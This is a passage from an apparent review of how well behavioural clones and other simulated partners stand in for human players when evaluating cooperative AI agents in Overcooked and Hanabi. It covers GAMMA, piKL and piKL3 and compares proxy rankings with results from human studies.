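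These tests were not fully independent, because the researchers had used the proxy to choose the size of the training pool. They tried pools built from 4 to 128 self-play agents, found that the score with the proxy leveled off at around 32, and used 32 from then on. The agent also came first with people, so this tuning did not make the wrong agent win.

The human games also help in judging whether clones stand still too much. Mahlau and colleagues suspected that the players recorded in 2019 stood still because they had too little time to react. Participants in the study by Strouse and colleagues played at 5 timesteps per second, compared with about 6.7 for Carroll and colleagues, and still rarely moved. Five timesteps per second is still fast, so a lack of time may still be the reason. But the result suggests that a proxy should stand still much of the time to represent people in a test at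 this speed.

### Generating partners instead of storing them

Even a pool of 96 partners may not include one who plays the way a particular person does. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that replaces the pool with a model that can produce new partners.

The model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder reads a recorded game, τ, and summarises how one of the players behaved in a code z of 16 numbers. The decoder takes the code and what the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action. The researchers train both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible:

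E[ Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, τ₍<ₜ₎) ] − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term is the behavioural cloning objective with the code as an extra input. The second penalizes the encoder's distribution over codes for the game, q(z | τ), for differing from a standard normal distribution, N(0, I), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the encoder could give each game its own isolated code, and a code drawn at random would probably fall in a gap where the decoder had learned nothing. The penalty should make random codes usually produce plausible partners, including some that mix the habits of players in the data.

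To train a candidate agent, the researchers draw a new code at the start of each game and keep it until the end. A GAMMA partner's code can include a direction, so the partner can keep to it for the whole game. This addresses the problem in the circling example, where a clone with no memory chose a direction again at every meeting.

The model needs far more games than anyone has recorded with people, so Liang and colleagues trained it mainly on simulated ones, 100,000 for each pool of agents. To steer it towards human play, they ran a small number of human games through the encoder, averaged the resulting codes and drew new codes from a bell curve centred on that average. They also fine-tuned the model on the human games. The new bell curve is as wide as the old one, so steering shifts the range of partners towards people without narrowing it. If people fall into two groups, the centre may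 lie between them, where there are few real players.

### Level with the clone, far apart with people

Liang and colleagues used a clone fitted to held-out human games to test the agents that had trained only with simulated partners. They refused to use this test for agents trained with human data, because they thought a best response to one clone could easily exploit a test with another, and its score would then no longer indicate how well it plays with people. They treated games with people as the decisive test for those agents.

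The GAMMA paper reports the proxy test for these agents in an appendix. The steered GAMMA agent learned faster than the best response to a clone but ended up no better. Nine agents were then tested with 80 people in two layouts, Counter Circuit and a new version of it called Multi-strategy Counter, in which players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin a dish.

| What the candidate agent trained with | Counter Circuit, with people | Multi-strategy Counter, with people |
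|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA partners modelled on human games only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA partners modelled on that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool (agents trained to score badly with each other) | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA partners modelled on that pool | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum Entropy Population pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA partners modelled on that pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
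| The same, steered with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

In Counter Circuit, the best response to the clone came eighth out of nine, and the steered GAMMA agent scored 70% more. A researcher who relied on the proxy would have had no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

The result was different in Multi-strategy Counter, where the best response to the clone finished third and its shortfall of about eight points was not statistically significant (p = .43). The proxy evaluation's finding of no clear difference was therefore reasonable there. One possible reason is that human data is especially useful in this layout because it shows which soups people choose to make. The CoMeDi agent, for example, never learned to use tomatoes. Another is that the clones for this layout learned from 38 new games of roughly the standard length, while those for Counter Circuit learned from the 2019 sessions.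 The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The proxy's results carried over to people for the agents that had never trained on human data. With the clone as partner, agents trained with GAMMA's partners did at least as well as agents trained with the original pool in every layout. With people, they had a higher average in all six comparisons in the table, and every difference was significant except the one for the Maximum Entropy Population pool in Counter Circuit. In the same study, with the same kind of proxy, the results failed to carry over in one of two layouts for an agent that had trained with a clone.

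### How a ranking can reverse

A proxy can be inaccurate and still rank agents correctly. If J(A, people) is agent A's average score with people and J(A, clone) its score with the test clone, the proxy's error for A is

e(A) = J(A, clone) − J(A, people)

and the difference that a researcher sees between agents A and B is

J(A, clone) − J(B, clone) = [J(A, people) − J(B, people)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

If the proxy's error changes both agents' scores equally, their ranking stays the same. This happens, for instance, when a slow clone makes every team deliver three fewer soups. The order reverses only when the error raises the worse agent's score relative to the better agent's by more than the real difference between them.

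Training with a clone can produce this kind of uneven error. A best response adapts to its training partner's mistakes, and a test clone can share many of them even if it learned from different games. This adaptation then helps it in the test, while an agent prepared for a wider range of partners gets no such benefit.

Standing still is a plausible example. Suppose the training clone and the test clone both spend most of the game in one place. A best response will learn to do nearly all the work alone. A second agent leaves some jobs to its partner, which wastes time with a passive clone but works well with people who join in. Their scores might look like this:

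| Hypothetical agent | Soups with people | Soups with the test clone | Proxy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the training clone | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agent that shares the work | 7 | 4 | −3 |

The proxy is perfectly accurate for the first agent but still ranks the two agents in the wrong order, because its error for the second agent is larger than the real two-soup difference between them.

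A participant in the study by Liang and colleagues described the best response to the clone in similar terms: "Agent did everything by himself; didn't see the onions on the counter". This is only one comment, but it describes the behaviour one would expect from an agent whose training partner seldom helped.

Some further evidence supports this mechanism. In the original study by Carroll and colleagues, the proxy exaggerated the best response's lead over self-play, as the mechanism predicts. When Liang and colleagues replaced the test clone with self-play agents that none of the candidates had met, the steered GAMMA agent did better than the best response to the clone, so their equal scores with the clone depended on the choice of test partner. They also mapped the codes of recorded games and found that the clone's games covered only part of the area covered by human games, which fits what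 Yu and colleagues found with delivery and cooking ratios. A best response to such a clone gets little practice in the rest of the area, and testing it with a similar clone will rarely lead it there.

None of these studies isolated the cause directly. The most informative experiment would test the same best response with clones that each differ from its training partner in one respect, such as the players they imitate, the network or the use of memory. If shared mistakes explain the result, the best response's advantage should shrink as the test clone becomes less like the training clone. People's ability to adapt is a poor alternative explanation for the result in Counter Circuit. Participants improved during the study, but adapting to an awkward partner normally narrows the differences between agents, and here the difference was much wider with people than with the clone.

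### Two comparisons from 2026

If shared mistakes are the main cause of reversals, a proxy should be more reliable when none of the candidates has trained with a clone. Two studies from 2026 are consistent with this, at least as to which candidate ranked first.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* introduces Cross-Environment Co-Play. The method trains a pool of self-play agents in many computer-generated kitchens, then trains a best-response agent to play with that pool, also across many kitchens. The best-response agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires some ability to anticipate its partner. When paired with clones, it had the highest average score over the five standard layouts, although it had never trained in any of them.

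In the human test, 73 participants each played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. None of the agents was a best response to a clone. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher in both layouts than the other five, which were Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population training, CoMeDi, an agent trained across many kitchens by self-play alone, and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner.

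The two tests therefore agree on the winner, but people played in only two of the five layouts. The study has no human check on the clones' results in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages or Forced Coordination. The significance tests with people also compare the new method with its five rivals, so they don't show whether those rivals ranked in the same order with people as with clones.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* made a more complete comparison, with seven methods in all five layouts. Its own method, State-Blocked Coordination, creates varied training partners by penalising them for approaching a chosen state of the game, such as a cook standing in a particular place. The partner then has to make soup another way, and penalising a different state produces a different habit. The candidate agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, but this penalty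 does not apply to it.

Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of method and layout. State-Blocked Coordination came first in all five layouts, both with the clone and with people, which is the broadest agreement in any of these studies. The researchers chose the method's two main settings by cross-play scores, so the result does not appear to come from tuning on the clone.

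### Other stand-ins for people

A researcher who distrusts clones could use cross-play scores instead, since they require no human data. The state-blocking study lets us check how well these scores would have predicted the human results. The table compares each method's cross-play score, averaged over the five layouts, with deliveries per game when its agents played with people.

| Method | Average cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
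|---|---|---|
| State-Blocked Coordination | 279 | 2.9 |
| E3T (partner is a mixture of the agent itself and random moves) | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 108 | 2.1 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |

Cross-play correctly ranks the best agent first, but the rest of its order is badly wrong. Fictitious Co-Play is a clear second in cross-play, yet E3T delivered almost twice as many soups with people. Scores on Asymmetric Advantages are much higher than on the other layouts, so it weighs heavily in the average. Without it, Fictitious Co-Play is still second in cross-play and E3T is fifth of the six.

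One problem with cross-play is that it pairs each method's agents with agents from that method's other training runs, so different methods face different partners. A method that produces weak agents scores low partly because both cooks are weak. A clone at least gives every candidate the same partner.

Another option is to simulate partners with hidden preferences, such as an aversion to picking up dishes. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with such partners and then with 36 people. Their agent, CooT, is a transformer that reads the last few games with a partner and predicts what a best response to that partner would do. The imitation agent in their comparison copied trained best-response agents, not people.

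| Agent, in Coordination Ring | Score with simulated partners | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Imitation of best-response agents | 26.2 | 51.0 |

Hidden-Utility Self-Play ranked first with simulated partners and last with people. Its first place means little, because the top three scores were close and its own score varied by about 10 points between training runs. More strikingly, it led the imitation agent by 15 points with simulated partners but trailed it by about 10 with people. Its training partners and the simulated test partners had the same general kind of invented preferences, which may have given it an advantage similar to that of a best response tested with a clone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CooT and the imitation agent also learned from games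 with such partners. The human test also differed in that each person played eight games in a row with the same agent, and CooT is designed to use earlier games.

### Human studies that contradict each other

A proxy that disagrees with one human study is not always wrong, because human studies also disagree with each other. In Strouse and colleagues' study, Fictitious Co-Play beat the best response to a clone overall when paired with human partners, and did at least as well in every layout. In Liang and colleagues' study, also with human partners, it scored about half as much as the best response to a clone in Counter Circuit and less than half in Multi-strategy Counter.

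The two groups used the same names for rather different agents. Liang and colleagues built their Fictitious Co-Play pool from 8 self-play agents, while Strouse and colleagues used 32. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, since Strouse and colleagues found that a pool built from 8 agents still achieved 9.1 deliveries with their proxy, compared with 10.6 for 32. To train their clone for Counter Circuit, Liang and colleagues could use the 15 sessions that Carroll and colleagues had released, several times as much data as the earlier training clone had. The learning algorithms and the agents' view of the kitchen also differed.

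Other results also conflict. Yu and colleagues reported that Hidden-Utility Self-Play scored higher than other methods when paired with people, but Wang and colleagues found it the worst of four methods. In the study that introduced GAMMA, it matched or beat Maximum Entropy Population training, but in the state-blocking study it delivered fewer soups with people. Each method did better in its inventors' study than in a later study by researchers proposing a competing method. The later researchers may have put less effort into tuning it, or it may depend on details that are hard to reproduce.

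The most useful evidence about proxies comes from testing the same trained agents with both proxies and real people. Comparing one research group's proxy results with another's human results mixes the proxy's error with the differences between the two groups' agents.

### When a proxy ranking is trustworthy

On this evidence, a clone is a reasonable guide when none of the candidates has trained with a similar clone and the gap between them is large. Tests with clones correctly predicted that Fictitious Co-Play would beat self-play, that half-trained partners would help, and that the two new methods from 2026 would succeed. Simulated partners can also expose serious failures before anyone recruits participants. In early experiments, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned their whole model on human games instead of just the decoder. The resulting agent did poorly with simulated partners, and with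 people in Multi-strategy Counter it scored 34, against 104 for the decoder-only version.

If only one of two candidates has trained with a clone, a loss for that candidate is stronger evidence than a win. A win may reflect mistakes shared by the clone it trained with and the clone used to evaluate it, while a loss comes despite that likely advantage. In Strouse and colleagues' study, the candidate trained with a clone lost, and the result held up with their human participants.

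Small gaps and places below first deserve much less confidence. How large a gap must be to trust it depends on how much the proxy's error varies between agents, the term e(A) − e(B) above. Researchers could estimate this variation by testing a few very different agents with both the clone and people, then ignore any difference with the clone that is smaller than the typical variation. The estimate would apply only to similar agents in the same layouts, so ranking clone-trained agents would require including some of them in the test.

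The published record probably makes proxies look better than they are. Most of these studies propose a new method, and a paper is easier to publish if the method wins with both proxies and people. Researchers also use proxies to decide which agents people will play with, as Strouse and colleagues did. An agent that does badly with the proxy but would have done well with people may never be tested with people, so this error goes largely unnoticed.

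The agreement may also be partly due to Overcooked itself. Gessler and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the original game is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination, because agents fail in it largely when they reach unfamiliar positions. If so, almost any partner that leads a fragile agent into such positions will expose its weakness, even if that partner imitates people poorly. They designed OvercookedV2 to include tasks in which experience of every position is not enough, and players must work out a shared protocol during the game. A proxy for these tasks has to reproduce what people mean by their actions, which matters even more in Hanabi.

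## Hanabi on Board Game Arena: 240,000 unfiltered games and players of different strength

The Overcooked clones learned from about a dozen sessions per layout, so their faults may come from too little data. Researchers can check that explanation with Hanabi, which many people play online. Researchers at Meta AI obtained 240,954 anonymised two-player games from the website Board Game Arena and fitted several clones to them. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) took this work furthest in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They built a model of players of different strength, trained an agent to cooperate with it, and tested the agent with people.

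The records contain every two-player game on the site over a certain period, unfiltered for quality. They therefore include games by beginners and by pairs who misunderstood each other. Carroll and colleagues removed sessions like these from their Overcooked data. The average score in the training games is 15.88 out of 25.

Even unfiltered records can be unrepresentative. Bard and colleagues informally watched online game rooms and noticed that people often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases any log of finished games. The Board Game Arena data also includes few strong players, because they tend to play on other sites such as hanab.live. Fukushima and Puphal describe a community there that publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to new members.

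### A clone that outscores its own data

Hu and colleagues set aside 1,000 games for validation and 4,000 for testing, and trained on the rest. Each game provides two records, one from each player's view. Whenever the training program uses a record, it randomly shuffles the five colours in both the observations and the actions, because the rules treat all colours alike. Shuffling helped an earlier clone trained on the same games, even with this much data, raising its self-play score from 19.93 to 21.01. In three-player Hanabi, with about half as many games, it raised the score from 13.07 to 17.46.

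The 2022 clone has a memory of the whole game, and its training stopped when accuracy on the validation games peaked. Its most likely action matched the human player's in 63.63% of decisions in the test games. This is far better than chance, since a player can have up to 20 options on a turn (five cards to play, five to discard and ten possible hints).

The self-play score of a policy cloned from these games depends heavily on how it turns probabilities into actions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested two methods in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Their clone averaged 8.81 points when it drew actions at random according to its probabilities, and 19.72 when it always took its most likely action. The people it had learned from averaged 15.88.

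The higher figure comes from something like a vote. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that an ideal clone averages the probabilities of the players it learned from. Under the paper's assumptions, drawing actions from this average cannot beat the best of those players in expectation. Taking the most likely action amounts to a majority vote, which can beat every player if their mistakes differ. For example, if 70% of players make the right move in some position and the rest make different mistakes, a clone that draws from the average errs there 30% of the time, while one that takes the most likely action never does.

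Zhang and colleagues tested this with networks trained on online chess games. Two networks, one trained only on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players up to 1300, each reached a rating of about 1500 when they nearly always took their most likely move. A third network, trained on players up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data. The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions, presumably those where weak players blunder.

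A majority vote should help even more in Hanabi, because two strangers on Board Game Arena may interpret the same hint differently, while two copies of the clone always act on the most common interpretation. The clone's self-play score therefore partly measures this agreement between copies.

Two copies of the clone that draw actions at random from its probabilities score 8.81, seven points less than people. If those probabilities matched human behaviour exactly, the scores should be roughly equal, so the clone has added errors of its own to those in the data. Jacob and colleagues looked through its games and found that many mistakes came from drawing low-probability actions, while others copied bad moves in the records. Such mistakes can lower the average score sharply because three failed plays end the game, and both studies score a lost game as 0. If errors are independent, a policy that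 wrongly plays a card on 3% of its team's 60 turns would lose about 27% of games, and one that does so on 5% would lose 58%.

The version that samples its actions is more careless than the average player, and the version that always takes its top action is more consistent. Hu and colleagues used the second version, which therefore never makes unusual mistakes or follows unusual conventions.

### Early use as a test partner

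Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) had already trained a human proxy on these games a year earlier. Their paper, *Off-Belief Learning*, introduced a way to train Hanabi agents without human data. At the first level, the agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been random, so a hint has only its literal meaning. At each further level, it interprets them as if the agent from the level below had chosen them, and simple conventions emerge in a predictable order. The researchers trained the proxy, a clone called Clone Bot, to find out how well such agents would do with people "without resorting to costly experiments".

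| Candidate agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play (colours shuffled in training) | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-Play trails the level-4 agent by two points in cross-play but by eight when paired with Clone Bot. Clone Bot's results also agree with a 2020 human experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which members of a board game club did better with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent. The sizes of the differences are not comparable, because that experiment let teams keep their points after losing all three lives. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) also tested their agents with a human-like proxy in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*.

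*Off-Belief Learning* presents its result as the best so far in coordination between people and AI, though no person played with the new agents. The choice of clone weakens this claim further, because the researchers picked the version saved during training that had the highest self-play score (21.01), rather than the one that best predicted human moves. This favours a version that plays well and coordinates with copies of itself, and it may have made Clone Bot less like the people on the site, who averaged more than five points lower.

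### Weighing the clone against search

The later work tries to keep the clone's conventions while correcting its mistakes. Jacob and colleagues proposed a method called piKL, after π, the usual symbol for a policy, and KL, for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(h, a) − λ Σ π(a) log[ π(a) / τ(a | h) ]

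Here τ is the clone, known as the anchor, and Q(h, a) is an estimate of the points still to come if the player takes action a after seeing h. The first sum rewards a high score and the second penalises distance from the clone. The solution is

P(a) ∝ τ(a | h) · exp[ Q(h, a) / λ ]

Each action's probability is the clone's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the action's value, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

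The program computes Q by search. The player cannot see its own cards, so a second network, the belief model, generates possible hands that fit the game so far. For each legal action, the program plays out the rest of the game with each of these hands and the clone in both seats. The action's Q is the average result.

The number λ sets how many points a departure from human play must add to the expected score. For example, the clone might give action A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%, while the search expects final scores of 18, 20 and 14 respectively.

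| λ | A (usual move, 18 points) | B (less usual, 20 points) | C (rare, 14 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 58% | 35% | 6% |
| 2 | 42% | 57% | 1% |
| 1 | 21% | 79% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 96% | under 0.1% |

Since A is initially twice as likely as B, B overtakes A when it is worth over λ ln 2 more points, which is 6.9 points at λ = 10 and 0.69 at λ = 1. Most choices between two sensible hints differ by less than a point, so at a high λ they depend mainly on the clone's original probabilities. Losing the last life, however, may lower the score by 18 points at once, which cuts the weight of the fatal move to a sixth even at λ = 10. Jacob and colleagues found the same pattern in their games, where the search mostly removed catastrophic failures and left the human-like signalling alone.

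They ran piKL on the Board Game Arena test games to measure its accuracy, then let two searching players play together.

| λ | Action-prediction accuracy | Self-play, drawing at random | Self-play, most likely action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| 10 | about the same as the clone | 15.23 | 21.98 |
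| Clone alone | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |

At λ = 10, the player scores six points more than the clone that samples its moves, and predicts people just as well. Its average of 15.23 is close to the human average of 15.88, so it is arguably the best model of an average Board Game Arena player in the table. A matching mean is weak evidence, though, as the Overcooked clones showed. With no penalty, accuracy drops to 25% and the score falls below the score at λ = 0.5. Each player's search assumes that its partner acts like the clone, which is badly wrong when the partner is also free to ignore the clone.

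### One policy with a skill setting

Jacob and colleagues ran a new search at every move, which is too slow for a partner that has to play millions of training games. Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary network to replace the search, using the following loop.

1. Fit a clone to the human games. It remains the anchor throughout, so later policies cannot drift away from human conventions.
2. Train a belief model on games that the current policy plays with itself.
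3. Generate 250,000 new games in which both players use piKL. Before each game, draw a λ for each player separately from one of four bell curves, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10.
4. Fit a new clone to these generated games, giving it the centre of each player's curve as an extra input.
5. Repeat from step 2, with the new policy playing out the games in the search, until the policy stops improving. One round was enough in Hanabi.

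The extra input works as a skill setting. When it is 10, the policy imitates players who stayed close to the human clone, and when it is 1, the policy imitates players who departed from the clone more readily to score points.

Step 3 accounts for most of the computation. The search runs 10,000 playouts for every move, so a single game takes about five minutes on one graphics processor. Generating the data took 500 processors 42 hours, or 21,000 processor-hours. The trained policy can play without search.

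The resulting scores are as follows. The last column pairs the policy with the regularised best response, an agent that trained with it.

| Policy | Self-play score | With the regularised best response |
|---|---|---|
| Human clone | 19.72 | – |
| Skill setting 10 | 21.81 | 22.99 |
| Skill setting 5 | 22.06 | 23.10 |
| Skill setting 1 | 22.66 | 23.34 |

A lower λ gives a stronger player, as it should, but average scores differ by less than a point between the weakest and strongest settings, and all of them are far above the human average. By score, the players range from strong to slightly stronger, rather than from average to exceptional as Hu and colleagues describe them. No setting reproduces a beginner who forgets a hint or plays a card on a wrong guess, because search removes such errors at every value of λ, and fitting a clone to the result averages away more of them.

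This suits the researchers' aim of giving their agent better partners than the plain clone, which they worried would be too weak to teach it how to play with good players. If the policy were used as a proxy for the public on Board Game Arena, it would leave out the lower half of players.

### Strength is not style

Covering a wider range of player strengths would still miss much of the variety among human players, because two equally good players can use different conventions for giving hints. Whether a candidate agent understands a player's hints depends on those conventions.

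In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues trained two partners besides Clone Bot, one that mostly hints ranks to show that a card is playable and another that mostly hints colours. An Other-Play agent averaged 22.81 points with the rank partner and 4.05 with the colour partner. The level-4 Off-Belief agent scored 14.46 and 21.78 respectively. A single scale of strength can't explain these scores, because the two agents did worse with different partners. Clone Bot itself uses both kinds of hint, depending on the situation.

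*Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2019) measures playing style directly, using two quantities other than the score. Risk aversion is the average probability, based only on literal information, that a card the player chooses to play will fit. Communicativeness is how often the player gives a hint when a token is available. The researchers divided each scale into 20 intervals and used an evolutionary method to search for the best rule-based agent in each of the 400 combinations. The search used no human games, so the resulting agents do not show which combinations people actually use. Researchers can still use the two measures to check whether a set of proxies varies as much in style as a set of recorded players.

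In piKL, λ only controls how far a player departs from the clone towards the moves the search favours. All four settings are anchored to the same clone, which blends the conventions of thousands of games. If a tenth of players read a hint as "save this card" and everyone else reads it as "play this card", all four settings will tend to start from the majority reading. The clone's memory may help it recognise a player who uses the minority reading partway through a game, but changing λ does not select such a player.

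Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) interpret the same idea more generously in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agents play a version of Diplomacy without conversation, in which seven players both compete and cooperate. Each value of λ stands for a type of player, and the researchers suggest that a mixture of types may capture different playing styles better than a single value. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two of their agents earned the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games. This shows that training with a range of λ can produce agents that do well among people, but it doesn't show whether the types resemble real kinds of player.

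A setting can instead come from differences in the human records. The GAMMA model for Overcooked learns its code from differences between the players in its games, though most of those games were simulated. In 2024, KataGo's developers released a network for their strong open-source Go program that, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, predicts human moves across players of all ranks and time periods. A weak setting in such a model can reproduce weak players' mistakes, whereas a weak setting in piKL is only the average clone with less influence from search.

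Hu and colleagues report how well the settings score, but not whether setting 10 predicts weaker players better than setting 1 does. That comparison is the natural test of a skill setting, and they could have run it on the human games. Jacob and colleagues came closer by measuring accuracy on games that ended with at least 10 or at least 20 points. Search seemed to help slightly more on these games, but they considered the evidence only mildly suggestive, partly because a game's final score depends on much more than skill.

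### A best response that stays near human play

The policy with the skill setting was a training partner for the agent that Hu and colleagues wanted to test. To discourage the agent from exploiting that partner's quirks, the researchers added the human clone to the learning rule. When the agent estimates how a game will continue, it assumes that its next action will be the one with the highest value of

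Q(h, a) + λ log τ(a | h)

with λ = 0.1. An action that the clone considers a hundred times less likely than another then needs to be worth about half a point more. The penalty is small enough to act mainly as a tie-breaker, in favour of the move that a person would expect.

The last component is another search, which runs while the agent plays. People may lead the agent into positions that neither of its networks met in training, where its preferred action could be disastrous. The search looks ahead with 5,000 playouts per move and a fairly high λ of 2, this time anchored to the best response. It mostly keeps the agent's choice unless the playouts reveal a serious mistake. The finished agent is called piKL3, after the three uses of the method.

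Researchers working on other problems have since used the penalty while training a policy, not only in search. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers by self-play with a penalty for departing from a clone of human driving. Hu and colleagues had said that the main limitation of their method was its need for large amounts of human data. In the driving study, 30 minutes of recorded driving, alongside some 60 years of simulated experience, were enough to reduce the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. With only ten minutes of recordings, the at-fault rate fell to 1.4%, but collisions of all kinds became more common than with no human data. The other road users in this test were replays of recorded traffic, which cannot react, so the trained drivers have not yet been tested in the way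 piKL3 was.

### Fifty-six testers and three partners

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a best response to the human clone that was trained without a penalty and played without search. They recruited 56 testers through Reddit, the Board Game Arena forum, Twitter, Facebook advertisements and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each tester played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played for more than 500 hours.

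Nobody could chat, and every player had a random username. The agents waited before acting, and waited longer when they were less certain, so that their speed would not reveal them. A team that lost all three lives scored 0. The testers rated their own skill, and the table gives their average scores with standard errors.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
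|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Both agents averaged higher than the human experts, although the margin over the plain best response is not large compared with the standard errors. Expertise was a poor predictor of success with strangers. Experts scored 23.14 with other experts but only 9.12 with beginners, presumably because they rely on conventions that beginners have never learned. Hu and colleagues add that experts usually play with people they know and are less interested in the standard two-player game.

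The agents, by contrast, did best with intermediate players in one case and, by a small margin, with experts in the other. Given the uncertainty in both scores, the plain best response did about as well with experts (16.93) as with beginners (14.82). A clone of Board Game Arena players would produce a similar pattern, since the site has many intermediate players and few who follow the conventions taught elsewhere.

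The experiment does not show which of the two agents is better. They differ by 0.45 points, with a standard error of about 1.8 if the two sets of games are treated as independent. The extra components in piKL3 might raise scores with such testers by four points or lower them by three.

### Experts over many games

The researchers suspected that piKL3 would have a clearer advantage with strong players, so they ran a second experiment. Experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and always knew which one they were playing with. They earned 60 cents for every point.

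| Experts playing with | Games | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best response | 111 | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 25 (22.5%) |
| piKL3 | 113 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 36 (31.9%) |

Neither the one-point difference (p = 0.097) nor the difference in perfect games (p = 0.058) reaches conventional significance. Hu and colleagues call both strongly suggestive, which seems a little generous, although a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. The budget did not allow tests with one component removed, so any real advantage could come from the better training partner, the penalty or the final search.

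### Why 23.19 became 16.73

The plain best response averaged 23.19 points with the clone it trained on, 16.73 with the 56 testers, and 21.21 with the experts in the second experiment. A researcher who had only the score with the clone would have expected nearly perfect play.

Much of the gap comes from games that scored 0. Hu and colleagues do not report how many there were, but the standard errors allow an estimate. A standard error of 1.27 over 56 games implies a standard deviation of about 9.5 points for single scores, which is large for a 25-point scale. If a share f of games scores 0 and the rest average m with a standard deviation of about 2, the overall mean is (1 − f)m and the variance is f(1 − f)m² + 4(1 − f). Solving for f and m gives the following.

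| Partner of the plain best response | Average score | Estimated share of games scoring 0 | Estimated average of the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training clone | 23.19 | 1% at most | 23 |
| 56 testers | 16.73 | 24% | 22 |
| Experts, repeated games | 21.21 | 7% | 23 |

(The first row assumes 5,000 games, the number behind the other simulated scores in the study.)

On this estimate, games in which the team kept at least one life went almost as well with people as with the clone. The clone failed to predict how often a team would lose all its lives. It interprets every hint as most players would and never makes careless mistakes, so a best response trained with it seldom encounters a misunderstanding that leads to a third failed play.

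The scoring rule magnifies the effect of these failures. Under the rule in the 2020 study by Hu and colleagues, teams that lost would have kept their points. If those teams had averaged 10 points when they lost, the testers' score would have been about 19 instead of 16.73, and the gap would have shrunk by over a third. But the stricter rule does not cause the failures, and the clone had almost none under it.

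Differences between the players must matter too. A third of the testers were newcomers or beginners, and both newcomers scored 0 with the plain best response. No agent could have averaged 23 with this group, given that human experts managed 14.54. The experts in the second experiment were better players, but they also knew their partner and played with it repeatedly. They averaged 21.21, compared with 16.93 for the fourteen experts in the first experiment, who each played a single game with an anonymous partner. The first experiment's average is too imprecise to establish that practice made the difference.

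Hu and colleagues emphasise overfitting. They find it suspicious that the plain best response scores 23.19 with a clone that manages only 19.72 with its own copy, and infer that it exploits the clone's flaws. It surely does to some extent, and Carroll and colleagues had avoided testing an agent with its own training partner. But overfitting to the plain clone probably doesn't explain most of the drop in score with human testers. The regularised best response trained with a different partner and under a penalty, and averaged about 23 with that partner. With final search added, it still averaged only 17.18 with the testers. The two agents' scores fell by nearly the same amount, though the human averages are rough enough to hide a difference of a few points. A more likely common cause is that both agents learned from partners that descend from the same clone and rarely blunder.

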